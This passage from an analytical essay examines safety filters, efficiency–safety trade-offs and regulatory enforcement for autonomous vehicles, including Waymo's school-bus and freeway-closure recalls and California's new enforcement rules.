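| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

Adding a filter after training lowered the score and made the flight jerky, because the filter repeatedly had to stop the policy from exceeding the limits. Training with the filter solved this, but with a light penalty, the drone could hardly fly the course without the filter. A heavier penalty restored the score, although every version still broke some limits when the filter was removed.

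*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls one cause *action aliasing*. In the queue example, the filter turns both holding speed and accelerating into the same gentle braking, so the car earns the same reward for either and never learns that accelerating is worse. The filter also keeps the car out of near-collisions, so the policy gets no practice escaping them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that simulated robots trained by a standard algorithm with a filter collided in 98% of episodes without it. They then trained the policy only on the corrected actions and had it copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions. With this training, the robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter.

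Many engineers would reply that nobody intends to remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, if the same filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats it as critical to use the same filter throughout, because the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

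That is a good argument about performance, but a safety case may count the policy and the filter as two layers of protection. If the policy alone causes a crash in one dangerous situation out of 1,000, and the filter independently misses one in 1,000, both fail in one in a million. If the policy relies on the filter and crashes in 98% of those situations without it, both fail in about one in 1,000. Manufacturers should therefore also test the policy in simulation with its filter switched off.

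### What a filter adds to accountability

A filter's braking formula can be inspected as easily as a published traffic-rule threshold. Whenever the filter overrides the policy, it can also record the proposed action, the constraint that action failed and the action that replaced it. After a collision, this record would help show whether the policy chose badly or the filter let a bad choice through. Eberhart and colleagues argue that a formal proof is useful to outsiders because it states every assumption, and an investigator can compare those assumptions with what happened on the road.

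A safety filter checks only the constraints written into it. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), work on driving filters has focused on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and checking that a manoeuvre is feasible. A filter limited to these checks would let a car illegally pass a stopped school bus as long as the lane was clear, and the manufacturer could still truthfully say that the filter had worked as designed.

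An override can also cause harm. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software of 258 vehicles because they could brake hard unexpectedly, for instance when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (NHTSA, 2025). In its review of the hard braking, NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox attributed the problem to its driving software as a whole, which sometimes wrongly predicted a collision. A separate filter that made the same false prediction would brake just as hard. The simplex proof does not cover this danger, because it assumes that whoever is behind keeps a safe distance.

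Emergency braking may also be the least thoroughly checked action. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies trajectories before using them and brakes when it finds no acceptable one, but the braking does not have to pass the same verification.

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a safeguard meant to reduce needless interventions by taking the policy's ability into account. The safeguard simulates what would happen if the policy stayed in control, and intervenes only if different braking or steering looks safer by a set margin. In simulated motorway traffic, it reduced collisions without intervening more often than safeguards based only on distances and speeds. But an inspector would have to judge the safeguard's traffic simulation and its chosen margin, which is much harder than checking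 a stopping distance.

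## The conflict between efficiency and safety

A safety filter that brakes whenever it detects even a slight risk prevents some collisions but slows many trips. Passengers notice the delay as longer *travel time*. Training usually rewards *progress*, the distance covered along the route at each step, because it can be measured before the trip ends. Other road users depend on *traffic flow*, the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour.

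Following distance shows how flow competes with safety. If every car in a lane drives at speed $v$, has length $\ell$ and keeps a gap $d$, the flow is

$$q=\frac{v}{d+\ell}$$

At 20 m/s, the first set of RSS values in the van example requires a gap of 56.5 metres, so a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,170 of them an hour. If the values assume harder braking, the gap falls to 36.3 metres and the flow rises to about 1,740. The more cautious values reduce the lane's capacity by about a third. But safer driving doesn't always make trips longer. Avoiding a crash keeps the lane open, and a car that notices a queue earlier can brake more gently and arrive no later.

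### The Pareto frontier

A policy is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other available policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Suppose an engineer has trained four policies for the same city trip. The numbers are invented, and a "conflict" means that another road user has to brake hard or swerve because of the car.

| Policy | Travel time | Conflicts per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
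| Patient | 30 min | 2 |
| Balanced | 25 min | 7 |
| Erratic | 27 min | 9 |
| Assertive | 20 min | 10 |

Balanced is both faster and safer than Erratic, so Erratic is not on the frontier and is the worse choice however one weighs time against safety. The other three policies are on the frontier, and choosing among them requires a judgement about how much time to give up to avoid a conflict.

A training program that uses a weighted sum makes that judgement with a single number $w$, the minutes of travel time that count as much as one conflict per 1,000 trips. It picks the policy with the lowest total:

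$$\text{Patient}=30+2w, \qquad \text{Balanced}=25+7w, \qquad \text{Assertive}=20+10w$$

Balanced beats Patient only if $w$ is below 1, and beats Assertive only if $w$ is above 1.67. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so the program never picks Balanced. It switches directly from Assertive to Patient as $w$ rises past 1.25. An engineer who finds Assertive too rude and Patient too slow cannot get Balanced by adjusting the weight.

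A limit on conflicts can select Balanced, which is the fastest of the four policies with at most 7 conflicts. The search method still matters, because a Lagrange multiplier is also a weight and would switch between Assertive and Patient in the same way. A car that chooses its style at random, driving assertively on 62.5% of trips and patiently on the rest, also averages 7 conflicts but takes only 23.75 minutes on average. Balanced is therefore on the frontier only if the car must drive the same way on every trip. One good reason to require this is that a pedestrian at a crossing cannot know which style the car has chosen.

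Changing a weight or a limit moves a policy along the frontier. A better sensor, planner or training method can move the frontier itself, for example by allowing 22-minute trips at 2 conflicts per 1,000. Researchers know only the best policies trained so far, not the true frontier. An experiment can show that this best-known frontier has moved if the new policy does at least as well as the old ones on every aim and better on at least one.

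### Experiments with rules, risk and speed

*On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning* (Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of how much traffic rules reduce efficiency. Forty simulated cars shared one policy on a small road network with nine junctions and no traffic lights. At each step, a car received a reward equal to its speed as a fraction of the maximum. In one version of the training, it also lost a point at each step for every rule it broke. The three rules required cars to slow down near junctions, keep a stopping distance and return to the right-hand lane. The team trained each version 20 times.

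The cars trained with rules crashed less and drove more slowly. Their speeds were also more alike, which the researchers interpreted as a gain in fairness. They then varied the number of cars from 10 to 80. Collisions kept rising with traffic when the cars had no rules, but stayed much lower when they did. Beyond a certain number of cars with rules, however, adding more did not increase the total distance driven, because the roads were congested.

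Adding the rules moved the policy along the frontier at best, since neither policy was better on both aims. The policy without rules was probably not on the frontier, because wrecked cars blocked the road and slowed it. The experiment tried only two weights, zero and one. A car can earn at most one point per step, so a single violation cancels everything it gains from a step at full speed. A smaller deduction might have kept much of the safety with less congestion. The distance rule probably added to the congestion too. Its formula treats an empty road as if another car stood at the limit of the driver's view, 50 units ahead. With the stopping distance that the paper describes in words, a car loses a point whenever its speed exceeds about 13 units, out of a maximum of 50, even on an empty road.

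A collision penalty alone gives the policy no feedback on the risky moments before a crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that grows with danger. Around every other vehicle, this penalty is highest at the point of contact and fades almost to zero at a desired clearance. Part of that clearance is fixed, and the rest grows with speed according to RSS-style formulas. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time to collision and starts at seven seconds.

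The team trained policies in the CARLA simulator at seven junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three others. The table compares the full reward to a version without the risk penalty, at half and full traffic density.

| Traffic and reward | Crashed | Left the road | Average share of route completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, without risk penalty | 35.5% | 0.2% | 72% | 3.26 m/s |
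| Half, with risk penalty | 19.6% | 7.3% | 79% | 3.47 m/s |
| Full, without risk penalty | 62.7% | 0.0% | 52% | 2.91 m/s |
| Full, with risk penalty | 38.8% | 12.8% | 63% | 2.78 m/s |

Measured by collisions and progress, the risk penalty improved both safety and efficiency at every traffic density, without trading one for the other. The paper's headline figure of a 21% average reduction in collision rates appears to mean percentage points. Collisions fell by about 42% relative to the reward in the table that has no risk penalty.

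The results are less favourable when staying on the road is counted as a third aim. The cars now left the road much more often, apparently to keep their distance from other vehicles, and Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. In full traffic, crashes fell by 24 points, but crashes and road departures combined fell by only 11. The reward also has no rule about yielding to pedestrians at crossings, and a policy that leaves the road to avoid a car could endanger people on the pavement.

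In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (June 2026) tried to avoid the trade-off by rewarding speed only while the car keeps the safe distances that apply. A neural network proposes to speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lanes. If a table of safe distances forbids that action, a second network trained without it proposes another, and a third network does so if necessary. The full system has 11 such networks and works much like masking.

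The researchers compared it with several other methods, including a Lagrangian one, and with ten people in a driving simulator. On an ordinary two-lane road, it never crashed in the tests, but neither did two simpler methods that also checked safe distances, and their rewards were within about 2% of its own. It improved the trade-off between efficiency and safety much more clearly when the car had to leave the motorway. It took the exit without a collision in 80% of runs, compared with 50% for the next best method.

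The new system performed less well when other vehicles were programmed to force their way into its lane. While merging, it avoided collisions in 95.4% of runs, against 89.7% for the best alternative, but two alternatives completed more merges, so it gained safety by giving up some efficiency. On a three-lane road, forced lane changes raised its collision rate from zero to 13.4%, while its average speed fell by only 9%, from 7.34 to 6.69 m/s. Slowing down more might have prevented some of these collisions.

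Yan and colleagues call their results "near Pareto-dominant", which is fair for the exits but too strong for merging. Their conclusion that the car stayed free of collisions in deployment holds only for ordinary traffic. The simulated car also received exact positions from the simulator. It drove no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), so the experiment does not show where the Pareto frontier lies at motorway speeds.

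### When caution becomes a cost to others

If a driving policy is scored only on its own speed and collisions, standing still counts as slow but perfectly safe. However, a stopped car also delays the drivers behind it, and if one of them is driving an ambulance, someone may die as a result.

European and UN rules therefore limit how much an automated car may obstruct other traffic. Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the system to adapt to surrounding traffic "in an appropriate safety oriented way", for example by avoiding disruption to the flow. The regulation's priority for human life still applies. The system must also respond appropriately to emergency vehicles.

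The UN regulation deals with *unreasonable* disruption, so somebody has to separate it from the ordinary kind. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal of 28 April 2026 for doing so. Under the proposed guidance, a car may join from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if other drivers then have to adjust their speed. One way to turn this into a cost is to subtract the delay that a careful human would also have caused:

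$$D=\max\big(0,\ \text{delay caused by the car}-\text{delay a careful driver would have caused}\big)$$

This needs a reference driver again, and a timid one would excuse a timid car.

A British proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would make the driving system itself always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles, and would delete examples that relied on remote staff. The driving policy would therefore have to handle a siren without human help. Another British proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would let the manufacturer use remote staff to handle instructions from police officers and other road-safety agents, such as "move out of way", or allow the agent to drive the car.

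Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reported in October that California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit would be a poor training target if an engineer copied it directly into a constraint. Half an hour is a very long time for an ambulance crew, and a policy trained to that limit would gain nothing by moving after five minutes instead of 29.

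These duties turn efficiency from a private aim into a second constraint. The company may still minimise travel time $T$, but only within limits on both conflicts $C$ and disruption $D$:

$$\min_\pi\ T(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d_C,\quad D(\pi)\le d_D$$

Suppose Patient delays other people by 9 minutes per trip in total, Balanced by 5 and Assertive by 3. With limits of 8 conflicts per 1,000 trips and 6 minutes of disruption per trip, only Balanced meets both. If a regulator then lowers the conflict limit to 5, only Patient is safe enough, and it breaks the disruption limit. Alternating between the three policies doesn't help, because the least disruptive mix that meets the new conflict limit still delays others by 6.6 minutes. A Lagrangian training program would keep raising the penalties for both violations without finding a solution, so somebody has to relax a limit or develop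 a better policy.

The EU regulation can create such a conflict on a single trip. After a serious fault, the car must stop in the safest possible place given the surrounding traffic, and it may not drive on until a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. If a fire engine comes up behind the car while the fault persists, the system must either break this rule or fail to make way. A manufacturer may provide a manual mode for use after such a stop, which lets a person drive the car at up to 6 km/h or steer it by remote control from no more than 10 metres away. This only partly solves the problem, because someone has to be there to take over.

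Giving priority to human life settles many ordinary cases, such as when a car delays commuters by waiting for a child to cross. It doesn't settle whether a car should cross a solid line to let an ambulance pass, because lives may be at risk either way. If crossing the line adds a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and waiting adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the patient dies, the car should move. A cost function that counts only the car's own collisions would make it wait. The car also can't know how ill the patient is, so a firm duty to clear the way is more practical than having the car estimate the risk each time.

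### Waymo's more assertive cars

For years, Waymo's cars in San Francisco were known for letting everyone else go first. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that this has changed. At a four-way stop, one car set off alongside the car next to it without waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Another began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. A local resident had heard of one rolling through a stop, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

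Waymo had changed the driving style deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding the service in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also said that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so the cars now go around a stopped delivery truck as a human would. Bindley said in a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that the company denied intending to make its cars bend the rules.

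After the change, a frequent passenger who had once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car was happy to ride downtown, though she sometimes found the gaps alarmingly small. The pedestrian at the crossing preferred the old, strict style. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins called the change bizarre and argued that it erodes the safety narrative that the case for self-driving cars depends on.

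Ludwick's argument is convincing for the delivery truck, because a car that waits behind it holds up everyone else. It is much weaker for the pedestrian, because accelerating a second earlier at a crossing saves the passenger a second and does little for the flow of traffic, while the pedestrian bears the added risk. Both maneuvers count as assertive driving, but only going around the truck helps meet a duty not to obstruct traffic.

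It is also unclear whether Waymo gave up some safety for efficiency or improved the trade-off between them. Better prediction of other drivers might allow a car to be both bolder and safer. The company cites a serious crash rate 91% lower than that of human drivers, but that figure covers 100 million miles, presumably including many from years when its cars drove more cautiously. Settling the question would require conflict and delay figures for the same streets before and after the change.

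### Who chooses the point on the frontier

Training puts a policy somewhere on the frontier, or short of it, even if nobody has discussed where it should be. In San Francisco, Waymo decided on the change and made it through software updates. The company has good reasons to want that power, since it knows its cars best and can correct a mistake quickly, but it also profits from speed. If the average trip falls from 20 to 19 minutes, each car can make about 5% more trips, while part of any added risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to it.

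Passengers could choose the balance between efficiency and safety themselves, much as they might ask a taxi driver to hurry. Letting them choose brisk acceleration on an empty road seems harmless, but they have no right to decide how closely the car passes a cyclist. Annex II requires that passengers be able to request a stop, which gives them a way to ask for more caution, but even this can affect other people if the car stops in a narrow street.

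A regulator has the best claim to decide how much risk or delay the public must accept, because it answers to the public. But the EU regulation leaves much of this choice to the manufacturer, which defines the criteria for acceptable remaining risk, taking into account existing accident data, the record of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. The authority then reviews the manufacturer's choice. Regulators would also struggle to set one balance between risk and delay for a whole country. If a busy city needs more assertive driving than a quiet suburb, as Ludwick's argument implies, the limits may have to differ from place to place.

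The most defensible division of decisions is for regulators to set limits on conflicts and disruption, companies to choose freely within those limits, and passengers to decide only about comfort. To set sensible limits, regulators need to see more than the one policy submitted for approval. They could require the manufacturer to test several settings in simulation, report travel time, conflicts and disruption for each, and repeat the tests whenever an update noticeably changes the driving style.

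For the invented policies, such a report would show that replacing Assertive with Balanced adds five minutes to each trip and prevents three conflicts per 1,000 trips, which is about 28 hours of added travel time per conflict avoided. Replacing Balanced with Patient adds only about 17 hours per conflict avoided. A regulator who accepted the first change but refused the second would need another reason, such as the delay Patient causes everyone else.

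## Checking and enforcing the constraints after deployment

A regulator checking whether a robotaxi kept a safe distance has to work from what the car recorded. Annex II of the EU regulation requires the automated driving system to log certain occurrences, such as a detected collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry must give the type of occurrence, the date and time, and the reason for it "as appropriate". UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a similar log, known as a data storage system for automated driving. It also records when somebody switched the system on or off and when the system prompted the human to take over.

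These logs mainly help to establish whether a person or the system was driving, and are much less useful for repeating the rule checks. To compute the margin for the German safe-distance rule, a program needs both vehicles' speeds and lanes, the gap between them and the time any cut-in began, preferably recorded several times a second. An entry for the start of an emergency manoeuvre contains none of this data. A car that follows too closely for an hour, without braking hard or hitting anything, may not create an entry.

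California requires more data, but only around collisions. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This requirement does not apply when a car drives past a school bus without hitting anyone.

The most useful list of data is in NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The regulator asked for video of every potential school-bus violation, from at least 30 seconds before it to at least 30 seconds after, along with a synchronised rendering of the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speed.

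| Record | When it exists | What it contains | Enough to replay the safe-distance rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UN logs | At listed occurrences | Type, date, time, sometimes a reason | No |
| California's recorder | 30 seconds before a collision | Sensor data | Probably, but only before collisions |
| NHTSA's 2025 request | Around each potential violation | Video, planned paths, predictions, speeds | Probably, if the company kept the data |

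A check that relies on the car's own estimates misses whatever the car failed to recognise, such as a row of cones, so investigators need the raw images or someone else's recording. School buses in Austin, Texas, for example, have external cameras, including some that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm.

The company also controls most of the evidence. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before it showed the dragging.

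### What counts as a reason

In a system built from separate components, an engineer can often look up the reason for an action. The log may show that the planner rejected the faster trajectory because the prediction component predicted that a van would pull out. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands produces no such record. It computes millions of intermediate numbers, few of which have an agreed meaning. A manufacturer could fill in the EU's "reason" field with "obstacle ahead", but somebody would have to infer that from outside the network.

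An investigator can infer why a policy acted as it did by running it twice on the same scene with only one feature changed, as in the test for bias against personal characteristics. If a car drove past a stopped bus and does the same when the investigator erases the stop arm from the images, the stop arm made no difference to what the car did. The test can mislead if the edited image looks unlike anything in the training data, or if two features would each have been enough to stop the car.

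It also requires the original images and the exact network that was driving. The European Commission's regulation defines a software identification number for the parts of the system that matter for approval. An investigator can use that number to identify which software to ask for, but somebody must have kept a copy.

A model's written reasoning may be an unreliable way to check whether its driving meets the constraints. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained vision-language models to reason in text before planning a trajectory. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed the planning scores, whereas removing the data on the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

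Training can make a driving model's stated reasoning match its actions more closely. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its trajectory matched the manoeuvre in its reasoning, and reported a 37% improvement in consistency. This makes the reasoning more useful to an investigator, who can at least rely on it to describe what the car did. But agreement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the action, since both may come from the same features of the image. A harder test would replace "the bus is loading children" with "the road is clear" in the model's reasoning. If the car still stops, the original sentence didn't cause it to stop.

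NHTSA's letter asked for written explanations, and it also asked for extra views of perception and planning wherever the video left the behaviour unclear. A manufacturer whose car runs on a single network may have few such views to provide.

### How much a clean record proves

The calculation that turned the EU's indicative death rate into 30 million hours of driving also works for a common rule. If a company examines $n$ independent encounters with stopped school buses and finds no violation, the highest violation rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

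$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no illegal passes, the true rate of illegal passing could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 stopped school buses a day would illegally pass one every other day on average.

The formula uses encounters rather than miles because a car can drive a long way without meeting a school bus. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a school bus. The California DMV requires companies to report their total mileage every quarter, but mileage is a much less useful denominator for a rule of this kind.

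The formula also assumes that monitoring catches every violation. If it catches only a share $q$, the bound becomes $3/(qn)$. With $q=0.2$, the same 3,000 encounters rule out only rates above one in 200.

Measuring the rate of fatal crashes requires far more driving. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but the Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving its cars before then, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona. If those were the only deaths, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national figure.

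Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash. Counting only deaths for which its cars were at fault would lower the bound to about 1.1, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude deaths that human drivers did not cause. The national figure also includes rural roads and motorways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. The mileage is encouraging, but it is not enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

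Every software update reduces the value of the earlier miles. Suppose a company has 10,000 clean encounters with its old software and 200 with the new version. One rough way to combine them is to count each old encounter as a fraction $w$ of a new one:

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n_{\text{new}}+w\,n_{\text{old}}}$$

If the update changed nothing relevant, $w$ is 1 and the bound is 0.03%. If the old encounters count a tenth as much, the bound is 0.25%, and if they count for nothing, it is 1.5%. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the fiftyfold difference comes from a judgement about the update. The company can support that judgement by running the new software on recordings of the old encounters, but the recorded traffic will not react if the new software drives differently.

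### California's notices of noncompliance

Since July 2026, California law has allowed police officers to issue notices of noncompliance to manufacturers. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers.

The manufacturer then has 72 hours from receipt to send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), or 24 hours if the officer marked the behaviour as potentially dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, according to the California DMV's memo to the industry. This gives the company good reason to comply, but the DMV still relies on the accused party to forward the notice. The officer has to send the department a separate copy only if the notice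 did not follow a traffic stop.

According to the California State Assembly's paper, the rules specify no penalty for a notice, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, a DMV spokesman said that the department decides what correction, if any, each incident requires, and that repeated violations can also lead to action against the permit.

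The department can also ask for the car's speed, acceleration, and braking and steering commands. The rules specifically mention audio and video from the start of the traffic stop to the end of the officer's visit. That footage would show how the car behaved towards the officer, but probably not the red light it ran a minute earlier, so the department would have to request the earlier footage too.

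Philip Koopman thinks a record of violations matters more than a fine would, because a few hundred dollars mean little to a large technology company, but documented violations let the department act on a pattern (Speedway Media, *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?*, 2026). Waymo's parking tickets support his point about fines. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports about 8,300 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 each. The company pays through a city programme for fleets. The weekly number of tickets rose in 2026, although the fleet was growing too.

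Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, so its notices could increase fivefold even if each car drove exactly as before. A pattern in the notices is therefore meaningful only if the department counts them as a rate, such as notices per car. That rate also depends on how many officers are watching.

### From a school-bus violation to a recall

Waymo's school-bus violations are an example of a faulty ranking of rules that was later corrected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that it had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. Sometimes a car stopped correctly for a bus with its stop arm out, then drove on while the arm was still extended because it had calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

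In rulebook terms, the duty not to obstruct took priority over the duty to remain stopped. The features behind this had been in the software for some time, but the problem appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Incident-free encounters with earlier releases could not have revealed it, and an engineer who reviewed only the school-bus rule might have found nothing wrong.

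The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Waymo noticed an increase in violations and identified the cause in October. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company fixed all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it had 12 citations linked to the fault. None of the violations led to a collision.

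Federal regulators learned of the problem from a single media report from Atlanta, which prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Later, after the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, Tanya Topka, the agency's head of defects investigation, asked Waymo whether it had a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it had stopped driving at the times the district requested. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district wanted the cars off the roads around schools during pick-up and drop-off until the company could ensure they would obey the law.

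Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December and filed the report eight days later. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so the recall's practical value was its public explanation, which gave dates and named the committees that made each decision. Failing to answer the agency's information request can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The violations continued, at least once for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

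A better-trained policy might not have needed a person's answer, but the person who answered made the error, which a constraint on the policy alone would not cover. NHTSA had defined the system under investigation to include anything on or off the vehicle that contributes to the driving, which is the right boundary for a duty that the company owes as a whole. Waymo could, for example, require a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. That would delay some drivers behind a bus that was only parked, but it would make a single mistaken click much less dangerous.

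Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another violation on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem, and NHTSA's new November inquiry is examining the same question. Closing a recall shows that every car received the update, but it takes many more encounters with school buses to establish whether the cars now obey the rule.

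### The bar on freeway driving

The next recall had a similar cause. In April 2026 six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

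Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. Its new software ranked construction zones higher among hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The second measure matters because the ranking helps only once the car has recognised the zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, before every car had the update.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

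These incidents came in groups because the cars share software and often meet the same closure. The sixteen construction-zone entries in the two recall groups and on Route 101 happened on only four dates, so they are closer to four independent failures than sixteen. Likewise, a thousand cars that pass one well-marked closure correctly provide little more evidence than the first few did.

The new regulations made this form of the bar possible. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and the California State Assembly's paper describes how the department had to negotiate a voluntary halving of Cruise's fleet in 2023. The DMV can now limit the roads, hours, area or number of cars, immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

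To have the freeway restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its corrections work. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The regulation calls for data on how the company has addressed the deficiencies but sets no pass mark. If the department wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one closure in 1,000 leads to an incursion, Waymo would need about 3,000 separate closures without a failure. Finding that many on real freeways may take a long time, even with specialists still testing there behind the wheel, so much of the evidence will probably come from simulation and closed tracks.

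### Fewer injuries and repeated violations

In its analysis of driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and the Los Angeles Times cites experts who caution that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Still, the difference is large, and it does not contradict the violations.

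Imagine a distance over which human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes and Waymo's cars have 180. Suppose the cars also illegally pass 24 stopped school buses, and that each pass has a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring a child. The passes would add 0.024 expected injuries to those from the 180 crashes. Nobody could detect that increase in the crash statistics, and the reduction in injury crashes would still be 82% with ten times as many passes.

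An average over city streets is also a poor guide to freeway construction zones, which make up a tiny part of the mileage. Most of the people at risk there are road workers, who would need a separate limit of the kind Britain's sixth draft principle suggests.

Injury rates and repeated violations test different parts of the specification. A low injury rate suggests that the parts concerned with collisions work well in the situations the cars usually meet, but it cannot separate the effects of the training, the planner and any filter. A repeated violation points to a more specific fault. In both recalls, either another aim outranked the rule or the car did not recognise that the rule applied. Engineers can correct either fault, but a reward that counts only crashes would not have exposed them, because none of these incidents caused a crash.

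Waymo has cited its low injury rate to put the violations in context. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, expressed confidence that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). School Bus Fleet reports thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin in one school year, the vast majority by humans, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars. Peña may be right, but human drivers also make up the vast majority of the traffic, so the comparison again requires knowing how often each group encounters school buses.

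Even a favourable comparison would not excuse the violations. The European Commission's regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, but it imposes the duty to obey traffic rules separately.

Strict enforcement can still leave some passengers less safe. If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as they are elsewhere, people who now travel with a human driver because of the DMV's freeway restriction face a greater risk. A regulator who ignored this could do more harm than good by taking a whole fleet off the road for a rare violation. The DMV's restriction largely avoids the problem because it stops only freeway driving, where the same failure returned after a recall, and leaves the city service running, where most of the evidence of safety comes from.
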